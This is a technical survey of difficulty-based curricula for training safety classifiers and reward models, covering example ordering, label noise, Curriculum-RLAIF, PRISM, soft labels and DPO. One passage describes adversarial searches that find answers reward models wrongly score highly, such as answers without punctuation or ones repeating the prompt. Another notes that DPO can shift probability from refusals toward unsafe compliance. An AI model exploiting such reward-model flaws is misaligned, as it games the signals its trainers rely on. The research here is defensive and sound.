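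AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, gained much more from filtering. After each round, it reweights the data so that the examples the last classifier got wrong carry half of the total weight. If the first classifier gets 50 mislabelled and 50 near-boundary requests wrong out of 1,000, the mislabelled ones carry a quarter of the weight in the next round. Removing them before training shifts that weight to the correctly labelled requests that the classifier got wrong.

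### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Most safety classifiers today are fine-tuned language models, so they start with far more knowledge than the image networks in these tests. Feng, Liu and Schütze (2025), in *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself*, tested the order of training examples on two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are old and small by current standards. The four tasks were two-way and five-way sentiment classification, hate speech detection in tweets, and natural language inference.

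Their score measures closeness to the boundary directly. Before any fine-tuning, the model fills in a blank, as in "this was a ___ movie", and the score is the gap between its two most probable classes. Besides the two sorted orders, the researchers tried mixed batches in which 60% of the examples came from a draw that favored hard ones and 40% from a draw that favored easy ones, or the reverse. These are the accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

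| Model and task | Random | Easy-first | Hard-first | Mixed, mostly hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two-way sentiment | 91.97 | 92.39 | 91.93 | 92.62 |
| BERT, five-way sentiment | 53.62 | 52.16 | 51.60 | 52.73 |
| BERT, hate speech | 91.67 | 90.95 | 91.23 | 91.64 |
| BERT, inference | 84.01 | 82.83 | 82.12 | 83.27 |
| RoBERTa, two-way sentiment | 94.11 | 93.92 | 93.54 | 93.27 |
| RoBERTa, five-way sentiment | 56.00 | 57.00 | 57.07 | 56.89 |
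| RoBERTa, hate speech | 92.18 | 90.96 | 91.43 | 92.53 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 87.11 | 85.73 | 87.39 | 87.47 |

The table gives little support to the abstract's claim of better performance than random sampling. Random order beats both sorted orders in five of the eight rows. Averaged over all eight, random order and the mostly hard mixture both score 81.3%, while easy-first scores 80.7% and hard-first 80.8%. With three seeds, differences of half a point could easily be due to chance.

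The mixed batches look better on hate speech, where the classes are very unequal in size. BERT's F1 rose from 73.6 with random order to 76.1 with the mostly hard mixture, while easy-first lowered it to 70.2. For RoBERTa, the mostly easy mixture gave the best F1, 77.3 compared with 75.3. This is modest evidence that a mixture helps with rare classes, but it doesn't settle whether the mixture should be mostly easy or mostly hard.

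Two tests on other tasks also found that order had little effect. On synthetic deductive-reasoning problems, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for curricula over random sampling at a fixed training budget, whether the models learned from worked examples or by reinforcement learning. *Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction* (2026) compares easy-first and hard-first training in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. On one accuracy measure, easy-first scored 0.812 and hard-first 0.816.

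Shuffled training remains the default, and researchers use it as the baseline for curricula. *mR3* (2025), a paper on training reward models, calls it standard training even though an easy-first order did best on its validation set.

### Easy-first, hard emphasis or no order

The case for easy-first order is strongest when training is short. Wu and colleagues' short runs had clean labels, so filtering out bad labels can't explain the gain, and at 1,760 steps neither hard-first nor random order matched easy-first. Research on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, also supports it. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) reports that curricula reached the baseline's performance in 18–45% fewer steps. To separate the effect of order from that of selection, the researchers took the data that three successful curricula had used up to their best point,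 shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled subsets beat random sampling from the full data, but the ordered versions beat both.

A fine-tuning run is also short, often only a few passes through the data, yet easy-first ordering did no better than shuffling in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining may already have covered what the easy examples teach. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on only 64 examples of two-way sentiment, the easiest examples gave 52% accuracy, close to guessing, while a random set gave 81% and the hardest gave 84%. Easy-first ordering has also helped most clearly in small models. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) found that moving from simplified to ordinary text helped a language model with 124 million parameters but not one with 256 million, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that order affected training stability most in small models.

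Supporters of emphasizing hard examples can cite that 84% and the filtered AdaBoost, which had the highest average for both kinds of model in the 52-dataset comparison. They can also cite the theory that an example helps most when it is hard for the current model but easy for the best one. But AdaBoost needed clean labels to do well, and training on hard examples first never helped in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

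A classifier also needs easy examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production safety classifier that its developers repeatedly retrain on new traffic. They keep every request that the current version gets wrong or is uncertain about, but only a sample of the easy ones. Dropping all the easy ones lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points. With the sample included, training used 2,740 of the 4,000 new requests in one deployment and 2,235 in the other. F1 was 98.6 and 98.4 respectively, compared with 97.3 and 98.5 for the full batch. This method greatly reduces training with almost no loss of accuracy, but the savings come from choosing which examples to keep rather than from ordering them.

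The remaining view is that order matters little once the data are fixed. This fits the results from Wu and colleagues' long runs, the fine-tuned classifiers and the two tests from 2026, but not those from the short runs. It may also hold partly because of how people usually set the learning rate. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on ten arrangements of one dataset with conflicting labels. Results differed between arrangements by 2.2 times the noise level when the learning rate followed a cosine decay, and by 11.6 times when it stayed constant.

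For a team fine-tuning a language model as a safety classifier, these results favor using checked labels and either shuffling the examples or keeping a constant mixture of easy and hard ones. Easy-first ordering is worth testing when the run is very short, the model is small, or there are too many labels to check. Hard-first ordering has the least support, because a mixture can emphasize hard examples just as much without putting the mislabeled ones first.

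### How schedules fail

A schedule that emphasises hard examples can make the model forget easy ones. When this happens, accuracy on easy held-out requests falls while accuracy near the boundary rises. Hard-example mining especially risks this because, in the 1,000-request example, it never draws an easy request. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier that judges each training request three times. Its developers then drop the requests it gets right every time and give it extra training on those it always gets wrong. But a model that is right 80% of the time on a request has a 51% chance of getting it right all three times and having it dropped. Keeping a random sample of the requests the model seems to have mastered in every batch is an easy safeguard.

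Filtering out too many high-loss examples can remove the near-boundary ones along with the mislabelled ones. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) recommends removing the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely noise, then fine-tuning on the remaining ones with above-average loss. For the 1,000 requests, that cut would remove the 50 mislabelled ones, all 100 near-boundary ones and 50 medium ones. The cut should match the label error rate, which the team can estimate by having judges recheck a sample.

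Hard examples can also shift the class proportions, because they rarely divide evenly between the classes. In the production classifier, they were mostly harmful requests in one deployment and mostly harmless ones in the other. If a balanced dataset yields a hard set that is 80% harmful, training on that set alone multiplies the odds of "harmful" by four, so a request that should get a probability of 0.5 gets 0.8. The developers corrected the imbalance by keeping more easy examples from the class the model already handled well. Reversing those sampling rates raised the false-positive rate in one deployment from 1.5% to 8.0%.

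A classifier's accuracy can rise even when it neglects some classes. On five-way sentiment, BERT reached 39.2% accuracy when trained on the 64 hardest examples and 36.6% when trained on random ones, but its F1 was lower with the hardest examples (24.3 versus 31.2), probably because it neglected some classes. Teams should therefore check error rates for each class.

Both easy-first and hard-heavy schedules can make a classifier overconfident near the boundary. Sorting by loss puts examples whose labels agree with the scoring model first, so an easy-first pool contains almost no disagreement. On such data, the logistic loss keeps falling as the classifier's scores grow more extreme. If the score should rise by 1 per unit of distance from the boundary but training on easy examples makes it rise by 3, a request half a unit away gets a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.62. A hard-heavy schedule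 can also cause overconfidence by repeating disputed labels until the classifier memorises them. In both cases, when the classifier assigns 90% probability to its predicted labels for held-out near-boundary requests, those predictions will be correct less than 90% of the time.

The last failure is easy to overlook because it comes from the learning rate rather than the data. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, so later examples have less influence. In the linear easy-first schedule, the first near-boundary requests arrive 65% of the way through training. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to zero, it has fallen to 27% of its peak by then, and it is below 10% when the pool is complete. Weighted by the learning rate, near-boundary requests get only about 5% of the training they would get under shuffling.

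Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Sorting the training text from low to high quality clearly beat shuffling it when the learning rate was constant, but the advantage shrank as the rate decayed more. Two changes restored much of the advantage: stopping the decay at about a third of the peak rate, and replacing decay with an average of the last few saved versions of the model.

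*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that the best data schedule can depend on how the learning rate changes. The experiments added a fixed amount of mathematical text during the later training of language models. Mixing the text in early worked better than saving it for the end when the learning rate decayed throughout, but worse when the rate was constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after introducing the new text and lowering it only over the last 10–40% of the remaining steps. In the linear easy-first schedule, that would mean starting the decay between 86% and 97% of the way through. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly found that adding curated text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered scores under cosine decay.

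These were all pretraining experiments, and none of them ordered examples by closeness to a class boundary, so the exact percentages may not carry over to classifiers. A team can check its own run with a method from *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), which computes the finished model's loss on every training batch and plots the losses in training order. The curve is lowest for the batches that had the strongest lasting effect on the model, and placing high-quality data at that point gave the best validation loss in the paper's experiments. Because near-boundary batches have a higher loss wherever they appear in training, the team should draw the curve from a shuffled run with the same learning-rate schedule, then check whether its planned near-boundary phase falls near the low point.

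## Curricula for reward models

Designers can control difficulty more directly when training a reward model than a safety classifier, because each example is a pair of answers and they choose which answers to pair. An answer written to be good and one written to be bad make an easy pair, while two ordinary answers from the same chatbot usually make a hard one. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) uses this difference to build an easy-first curriculum without scoring any pairs. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model labels the preference pairs instead of a person.

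### Building easy and hard pairs

Suppose a user says their boss is always mean and asks what to do. Lin and colleagues have a language model answer such prompts in three ways: with an added instruction to be helpful, with an added instruction to be unhelpful, and with no added instruction. They combine the answers into four sets of pairs, one for each stage of the curriculum:

1. contrastive pairs, which set a helpful-instruction answer against an unhelpful-instruction one;
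2. bridging pairs of an uninstructed answer and an unhelpful-instruction one;
3. bridging pairs of a helpful-instruction answer and an uninstructed one;
4. random pairs of two uninstructed answers.

Each stage uses a quarter of the prompts. In the first three stages the instructions determine the label, so only the random pairs need a judge. The judge is Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, which writes out its reasons before choosing. It sees each pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour an answer for its position.

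Models don't always follow the instructions, so some of these automatic labels are wrong. When GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs, it preferred the supposedly worse answer in 4–6% of the harmlessness pairs that Llama 3 8B wrote, and in 14–15% of the helpfulness pairs from the smaller Gemma 2B. The rate never exceeded 3.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. Small models may therefore produce noisy labels even in the easier stages.

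### Reward distance

To check that the stages really differ in difficulty, Lin and colleagues measured each pair's reward distance,

$$\Delta r = |r(y_1) - r(y_2)|,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers and $r$ is a reward model that has already finished training. They first tested the measure on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers had rated their own confidence from 1 to 9. Pairs with higher confidence generally had larger reward distances. Llama 3.3 70B also agreed with the human labels less often when confidence was low, so the hard pairs had noisier AI labels.

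The most common reward distance, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from near 5 in the first stage to near 0 in the last. The stages overlapped widely, so some contrastive pairs were harder than some random ones.

Reward distance is the absolute value of the margin. Like other label-free scores, it doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct predictions. Its scale also differs between reward models, and a distance of 2 means 88% expected agreement only if the model is calibrated.

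Instead of constructing pairs, a designer can sort existing ones by reward distance. If the model being trained does the sorting, it scores all the pairs, trains on the quarter with the largest distances, then rescores the rest. With four stages, the number of scorings is $1 + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{2} = 2.25$ times the number of pairs in the dataset. Constructing the pairs avoids this scoring, and the judge only has to evaluate a quarter of the pairs.

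### How much of the gain comes from the order

Lin and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy, the chatbot that reinforcement learning adjusts to earn higher rewards. GPT-4o then compared the policy's answers with those of the original model on 1,000 prompts. These are the policy's win rates for Llama 3 8B, with the same number of training pairs in every row:

| Training data and order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
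|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, no curriculum | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Contrastive pairs, no curriculum | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Four stages, easy-first | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Four stages, shuffled | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Four stages, reversed | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gradual change from contrastive to random pairs | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Random pairs, sorted by the model in training | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
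| Pairs from all four stages, sorted by the model in training | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Easy-first training beat the reversed order by 11 to 13 points on this model and by 6 to 13 on the other two. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large and consistent. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about one point, and the standard deviation between runs in the main experiments was at most four points.

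The gap may still have little to do with difficulty, because the stages also differ in where their answers and labels come from. During reinforcement learning, the reward model ranks answers that the policy writes without added instructions. Only the random pairs consist entirely of such answers, and only they have labels from a judge. The easy-first order ends with these pairs, while the reversed order ends with contrastive pairs, which a reward model may be able to rank by recognizing the wording of an answer written to be unhelpful. If the last stage has the most influence, the reversed order would do worse even if all the stages were equally hard. Experiments on human learners also have this problem of separating the effect of difficulty from that of recency.

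The shuffled condition doesn't settle this, because Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the four stages, not the individual pairs. A shuffled run still ends on a single kind of pair, and only a quarter of the possible orders end on random pairs. The ordinary baseline would mix individual pairs from all four stages in every batch, but none of their runs does this.

Recency can't explain everything, however. The gradual schedule also ends on random pairs, raising their share from zero to 100%, yet its win rate for harmlessness was only 0.86. But it has no bridging pairs, so it differs in both data and order.

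A better test of order uses only random pairs, which have the same source and judge. Sorting them by the training model's own reward distance, largest first, raised the win rate by an average of 2.9 points across the three models and three tasks. Sorting by the distances of a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it by an average of 1.1 points, but lowered it in four of the nine cases. This suggests that order alone raises the win rate by perhaps one to three points. The effect could be larger in a dataset with a wider range of difficulty, since random pairs include few very easy ones.

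A policy's win rate is also an indirect measure of its reward model. For Gemma 2B, the reward model trained on contrastive pairs was less accurate on helpfulness than the one trained on random pairs (0.67 vs. 0.69), but the policy trained with it won slightly more often (0.87 vs. 0.86). GPT-4o both judged the policies and checked the bridging labels, so any bias it has could have affected both.

The paper's appendix reports how often the reward models themselves agreed with human labels:

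| Base model and training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, random pairs | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2B, four stages, easy-first | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, random pairs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, four stages, easy-first | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The whole method produced better reward models, with gains of 3 to 9 points, but it is unclear whether the order of the stages was responsible because the appendix gives no accuracies for the shuffled or reversed stages.

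The 0.89 for summaries is surprisingly high. The researchers in Stiennon et al.'s study agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons. If each of them picks the majority's choice 89% of the time, two of them agree $0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 80\%$ of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then match one person's label only 89% of the time on the easiest pairs and 77% on the hardest. Either most of the test pairs were easy, or their labels were more consistent than the researchers' judgements.

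### PRISM: a curriculum for single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that such models often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible. The training data is part of the cause. In PRM800K, a public collection of labelled mathematics solutions, 73% of the steps are correct, but only 14% of the complete solutions are.

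The PRISM method trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect, using the Bradley-Terry loss. To get more pairs, it takes a later step from the same solution and labels it incorrect at the current point because it comes too early. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. Some of the added labels may be wrong, since a good solver can sometimes skip a step.

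PRISM's difficulty score is the margin, the reward of the correct step minus that of the incorrect one. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −1 and 1. PRISM discards every pair with a negative margin as too hard to learn from reliably. It sorts the others into four bins and trains on the largest margins first. In the main run, the bins contained:

- 75,000 pairs with margins from 0.5 to 1;
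- 23,500 from 0.3 to 0.5;
- 23,500 from 0.2 to 0.3;
- 10,000 from 0.1 to 0.2.

The bins total 132,000 pairs, which suggests that filtering removed about 88,000. Some of those pairs were probably mislabelled. But a negative margin also means the model scored the wrong step higher, which is the error PRISM is supposed to correct. The bins stop at 0.1, so this curriculum approaches the boundary but leaves out the pairs closest to it.

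These are the results on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement whose overall measure is the PRMScore:

| Training | PRMScore | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5 | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| 12,000 pairs, no curriculum | 67.0 | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 67.3 | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| 132,000 pairs, each step trained separately | 65.6 | 67.0% | 6.0% |
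| 132,000 pairs, curriculum (PRISM) | 68.0 | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Only the two runs with 12,000 pairs isolate the curriculum's effect, which was a gain of 0.3 points. Training on pairs without a curriculum had already added 1.5 points. The full method accepted far fewer incorrect steps, but no run used the 132,000 pairs with the same loss and no curriculum, so the curriculum's share of that improvement is unknown.

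The hardest bins changed the balance of errors more than overall accuracy. In the main run, the last bin left the PRMScore at 68.0. The curriculum for a second model, ReasonEval-7B, continued down to a margin of zero. Its last bin, from 0 to 0.1, left the score at 62.3, but the model accepted fewer incorrect steps (61.7%, down from 66.8%) and rejected more correct ones (13.6%, up from 9.9%). On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, average F1 over four problem sets was 73.0 for the starting model, 73.1 after the first stage and 72.3 after the third.

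Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting fewer wrong steps is worth rejecting more correct ones. Suppose a system generates many solutions and picks one that the reward model accepts. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct and the reward model accepts a share $\alpha$ of the incorrect ones, then even without false rejections the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

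With $p = 0.5$, this limit is 59% for $\alpha = 0.69$ and 68% for $\alpha = 0.47$. Generating more solutions doesn't raise it. But if the reward model's only errors are rejections of correct solutions, generating more will eventually produce one that it accepts. The argument is sound for this use, but it supports a stricter reward model rather than a particular training order.

### Choosing informative pairs

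A team that hasn't yet paid for labels may gain more from choosing which pairs to label than from ordering them afterwards. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight ways of choosing and preferred D-optimal design, which selects the batch of pairs whose summed Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant.

Maximising the determinant of the information matrix favours batches whose pairs differ in varied ways. Suppose answers differ only in accuracy and politeness, and the model gives every pair a predicted probability of 0.5. If two pairs each differ by one unit of accuracy, the matrix has 0.5 for accuracy and 0 for politeness, so its determinant is zero. If one pair differs by one unit of accuracy and the other by one unit of politeness, the matrix has 0.25 for each, and its determinant is 0.0625. A rule that selects the pairs with predictions nearest 0.5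 would rank the two batches equally.

In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. They then retrained a small network on all the labels collected so far. Choosing pairs by D-optimal design led to better and more consistent rankings than choosing pairs with predicted probabilities nearest 0.5, and it worked better with small batches. The labels came from an existing reward model instead of human annotators, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when people disagree about close pairs.

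Selecting pairs can also magnify an AI judge's biases, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge overrates long answers. If length and accuracy are unrelated in the full collection, this bias may have little effect on the reward for accuracy. But if the more accurate answer is also longer in most of the selected pairs, the reward model will overestimate how much accuracy matters. Human labels on a random sample of the selected pairs would reveal this.

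Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so they can reach different verdicts when they judge the same pair several times. The share of correct verdicts then serves as a difficulty score. If reinforcement learning rewards each attempt relative to the others on the same pair, a pair contributes nothing when every attempt gives the same verdict. With eight attempts, this happens 66% of the time for a pair that the model gets right 95% of the time, but less than 1% of the time for one that it gets right half the time. Filtering out the unanimous pairs saves computation and removes mislabelled pairs where the model always disagrees with the label. But it keeps nearly all the pairs whose labels are effectively random, so their share of the training data rises.

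### Training on the model's failures

Adversarial training searches for answers to which a reward model gives badly wrong scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. Each such answer becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, with a good ordinary answer as the preferred one. They found that Nvidia's Nemotron 340B reward model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and that a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork rewarded answers that merely repeated the prompt.

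Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the failures were too similar to one another.

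Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The researchers had used RewardBench to decide which version of each model to keep, so it wasn't an independent test. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start from the easiest preference pairs, the 5% with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence a reward model. For each preferred answer, a language model trained on the same preferences proposes likely next words, and the method picks words that lower the reward. The result should still be a good answer, but with a low score. A similar procedure generates bad answers with high scores. Adding these misscored answers to the training data made the reward models more robust on average when the researchers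 padded, capitalised, repeated or misspelled parts of the test answers.

Both methods train on pairs with negative margins, which PRISM throws away. They can do so because the way they construct a pair gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust its label. When people checked Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on three reward models, they agreed that the high-scoring answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. A team should have people check such pairs before training on them.

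### A plan for 40,000 pairs

Suppose a team has 40,000 labelled pairs of ordinary answers for training. It has another 2,000 for validation, with different prompts and five judges per pair. The evidence that the order of training examples matters is modest, so the plan should require few resources and do no harm if order doesn't matter.

The team first scores each training pair by cross-validation. It then multiplies all the distances by one constant, chosen so that the predicted agreement matches the validation judges' votes, and sorts the pairs into four bins. The bin sizes here are illustrative.

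| Bin | Reward distance | Predicted agreement | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 or more | 88% or more | 16,000 |
| Moderate | 1 to 2 | 73–88% | 12,000 |
| Close | 0.3 to 1 | 57–73% | 8,000 |
| Near-tie | below 0.3 | 50–57% | 4,000 |

The bins include pairs whose label contradicts the reward model. In the close bin, about a third of the labels should favour the answer with the lower reward, because people disagree. Discarding those pairs would make the model overconfident about small differences. Contradictions in the clear bin are more suspicious. If agreement there averages 93%, about 1,100 pairs will have contradictory labels, and the team can send each pair to three more judges.

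Training has four stages of 10,000 pairs. With 100 pairs per batch, each stage lasts 100 steps.

| Stage | Clear | Moderate | Close | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Later stages include pairs from the earlier bins so that the model doesn't forget how to rank easy pairs. The team holds back new pairs from those bins for this purpose, so each pair appears exactly once and an ordinary shuffled run uses the same data. Stage 4 mixes the bins in the same proportions as the full set, so the run doesn't end on one kind of pair. The learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up and falls only in stage 4, so the model trains on the near-ties in stage 3 before the rate drops.

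Every 50 steps, the team measures accuracy on the validation pairs in the clear and moderate bins. If the validation set has the same proportions, there are 1,400 of these pairs, and an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of 0.9 points. The team skips to stage 4 if accuracy falls more than two points below its best value during stage 2 or 3, or if the first half of stage 3 hasn't lowered the loss on the close and near-tie validation pairs. In stage 4, the team keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, averaged over the judges' votes. That loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67 on a pair that splits the judges three to two.

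If the team has the resources for an adversarial round, it can search the finished model for failures, have people check them, and add about 1,000 pairs. It should then retrain from scratch with these pairs spread evenly over the four stages, because they are easy for people and their reward distance under the old model doesn't indicate how hard they are.

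## Preference pairs that are too close to call

When one answer's true reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge will prefer the worse answer 45% of the time, since $1-\sigma(0.2) = 0.45$. At a difference of 2, this falls to 12%. With only one label per pair, the labels for the closest pairs are therefore only slightly more accurate than chance.

Contradictory labels at these rates don't mislead a reward model on average. If a dataset contains many similar pairs with a true reward difference of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer a 55% chance of being preferred, which is correct. They do harm when the model memorises individual labels, or when they contradict the reward difference more often than Bradley-Terry predicts. Suppose judges also click the wrong button on one pair in ten. Agreement on pairs with a difference of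 2 drops from 88% to 80%, and the model learns a difference of 1.4. On pairs with a difference of 0.2, agreement drops only from 55% to 54%.

### Errors, disagreements and forced choices

A judge who misreads an answer makes a random error, and would usually choose differently on a second look. When judges really disagree, each would choose the same way again. For example, one reader of the beach-date summaries wants to know about the cycling, while another wants to know what the young man is asking. A judge who sees no difference but cannot mark a tie is forced to choose, and the label may then depend on which answer came first.

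A hundred judges can split evenly on a pair because they disagree about which answer is better, or because they see no difference but have to choose. To tell these cases apart, a team can show the same judges the pair again with the order of the answers swapped. Judges who disagree with one another will mostly repeat their choices, while judges who see no difference will often change theirs. Reversals on clear pairs give an estimate of the random error rate. Using an AI judge instead of people doesn't avoid the problem, since the AI labels in the Curriculum-RLAIF work matched human labels less often when the human labellers had been unsure.

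### Remedies that keep the pairwise loss

Dropping close pairs removes errors, disagreements and forced choices, but the effect on the reward model depends on how the pairs are selected. If pairs are dropped for having a small predicted reward difference, whatever the label, the remaining labels agree with and contradict the scoring model in their natural proportions. Dropping pairs with a low margin (the predicted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one) mainly removes labels that contradict the scoring model, which makes the reward model overconfident.

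A few extra votes correct most random errors on clear pairs. At a difference of 2, the majority of three judges picks the better answer 96% of the time, compared with 88% for one judge. At a difference of 0.2, using five judges instead of one raises accuracy only from 55% to 59%, and reaching 95% would take about 270 judges.

A soft label makes better use of the same votes. If a share $q$ of the judges prefers answer A, and $d$ is A's reward minus B's, the loss becomes

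$$-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$. Three votes out of five give a target difference of 0.41, whereas a hard label has no finite target. Soft labels suit real disagreement because they record the split as well as the winner, although the reward model still learns only the judges' average taste. Label smoothing is a cruder version that applies one $q$ to every pair. With $q = 0.6$, it sets the same target of 0.41 for a clear pair as for a close one.

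Judges should be able to declare a tie instead of being forced to choose. One extension of the Bradley-Terry model adds a threshold $c$, so that if $d$ is A's reward minus B's, a judge prefers A with probability $\sigma(d-c)$, prefers B with probability $\sigma(-d-c)$, and otherwise declares a tie. With $c = 1$, the probability of a tie is 46% when $d = 0.2$ and 22% when $d = 2$. Training on a tie pulls the two rewards together, while a forced label on the same pair would push them apart in an arbitrary direction.

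If judges also rate how strongly they prefer an answer, the team can add a margin term $\gamma$ that grows with the strength of the preference:

$$-\log\sigma(d-\gamma).$$

If the two responses in a pair have equal rewards, the pair gets a gradient weight of 0.50 when the preference is slight ($\gamma = 0$) and 0.88 when it is strong ($\gamma = 2$). This reduces the relative influence of close pairs, but also that of any evidence against a judge who was confidently wrong.

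SimPO, a method for training chatbots directly on preference pairs, subtracts the same margin $\gamma$ from every pair's reward difference (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*). In a reward model whose labels follow Bradley-Terry, a fixed $\gamma$ of 1 would increase a close pair's true difference of 0.2 to 0.37, or by 85%, and a clear pair's true difference of 2 to 2.9, or by 44%.

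### DPO and likelihood displacement

Most recent experiments on close pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without training a separate reward model first. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting chatbot as a reference and gives each answer $y$ an implicit reward,

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the chatbot and the reference give to the answer, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on these rewards.

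This loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −102, and training lowers them to −105 and −115. The preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.3, so the margin rises from 0 to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37.

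*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. When both answers become less probable, other answers must become more probable, and these may be worse than either. In the paper's experiments with unsafe prompts, probability could shift from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the request.

### MixDPO

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suspect that close pairs are especially prone to displacement, because small differences between similar answers can give unstable gradients. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers rated by language models, and measured difficulty by the gap between the two ratings. About half of the gaps were below 1. They split the collection into three groups by gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Groups with wider gaps produced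 better chatbots.

MixDPO sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest and trains on them with DPO until only the 7,387 pairs with a gap under 0.5 remain. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning for those pairs, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one.

The table compares MixDPO with plain DPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the chatbot's answer to one from a GPT-4 model. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench scores answers from 0 to 10.

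| Test | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.8% | 36.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.17 | 5.14 | 5.55 |

The 20-point rise in Llama's raw win rate is far larger than its standard error of one or two points, but the Arena-Hard result favored plain DPO. The comparison was also uneven, because Pang and colleagues tried several learning rates for MixDPO but used plain DPO models that SimPO's developers had already released.

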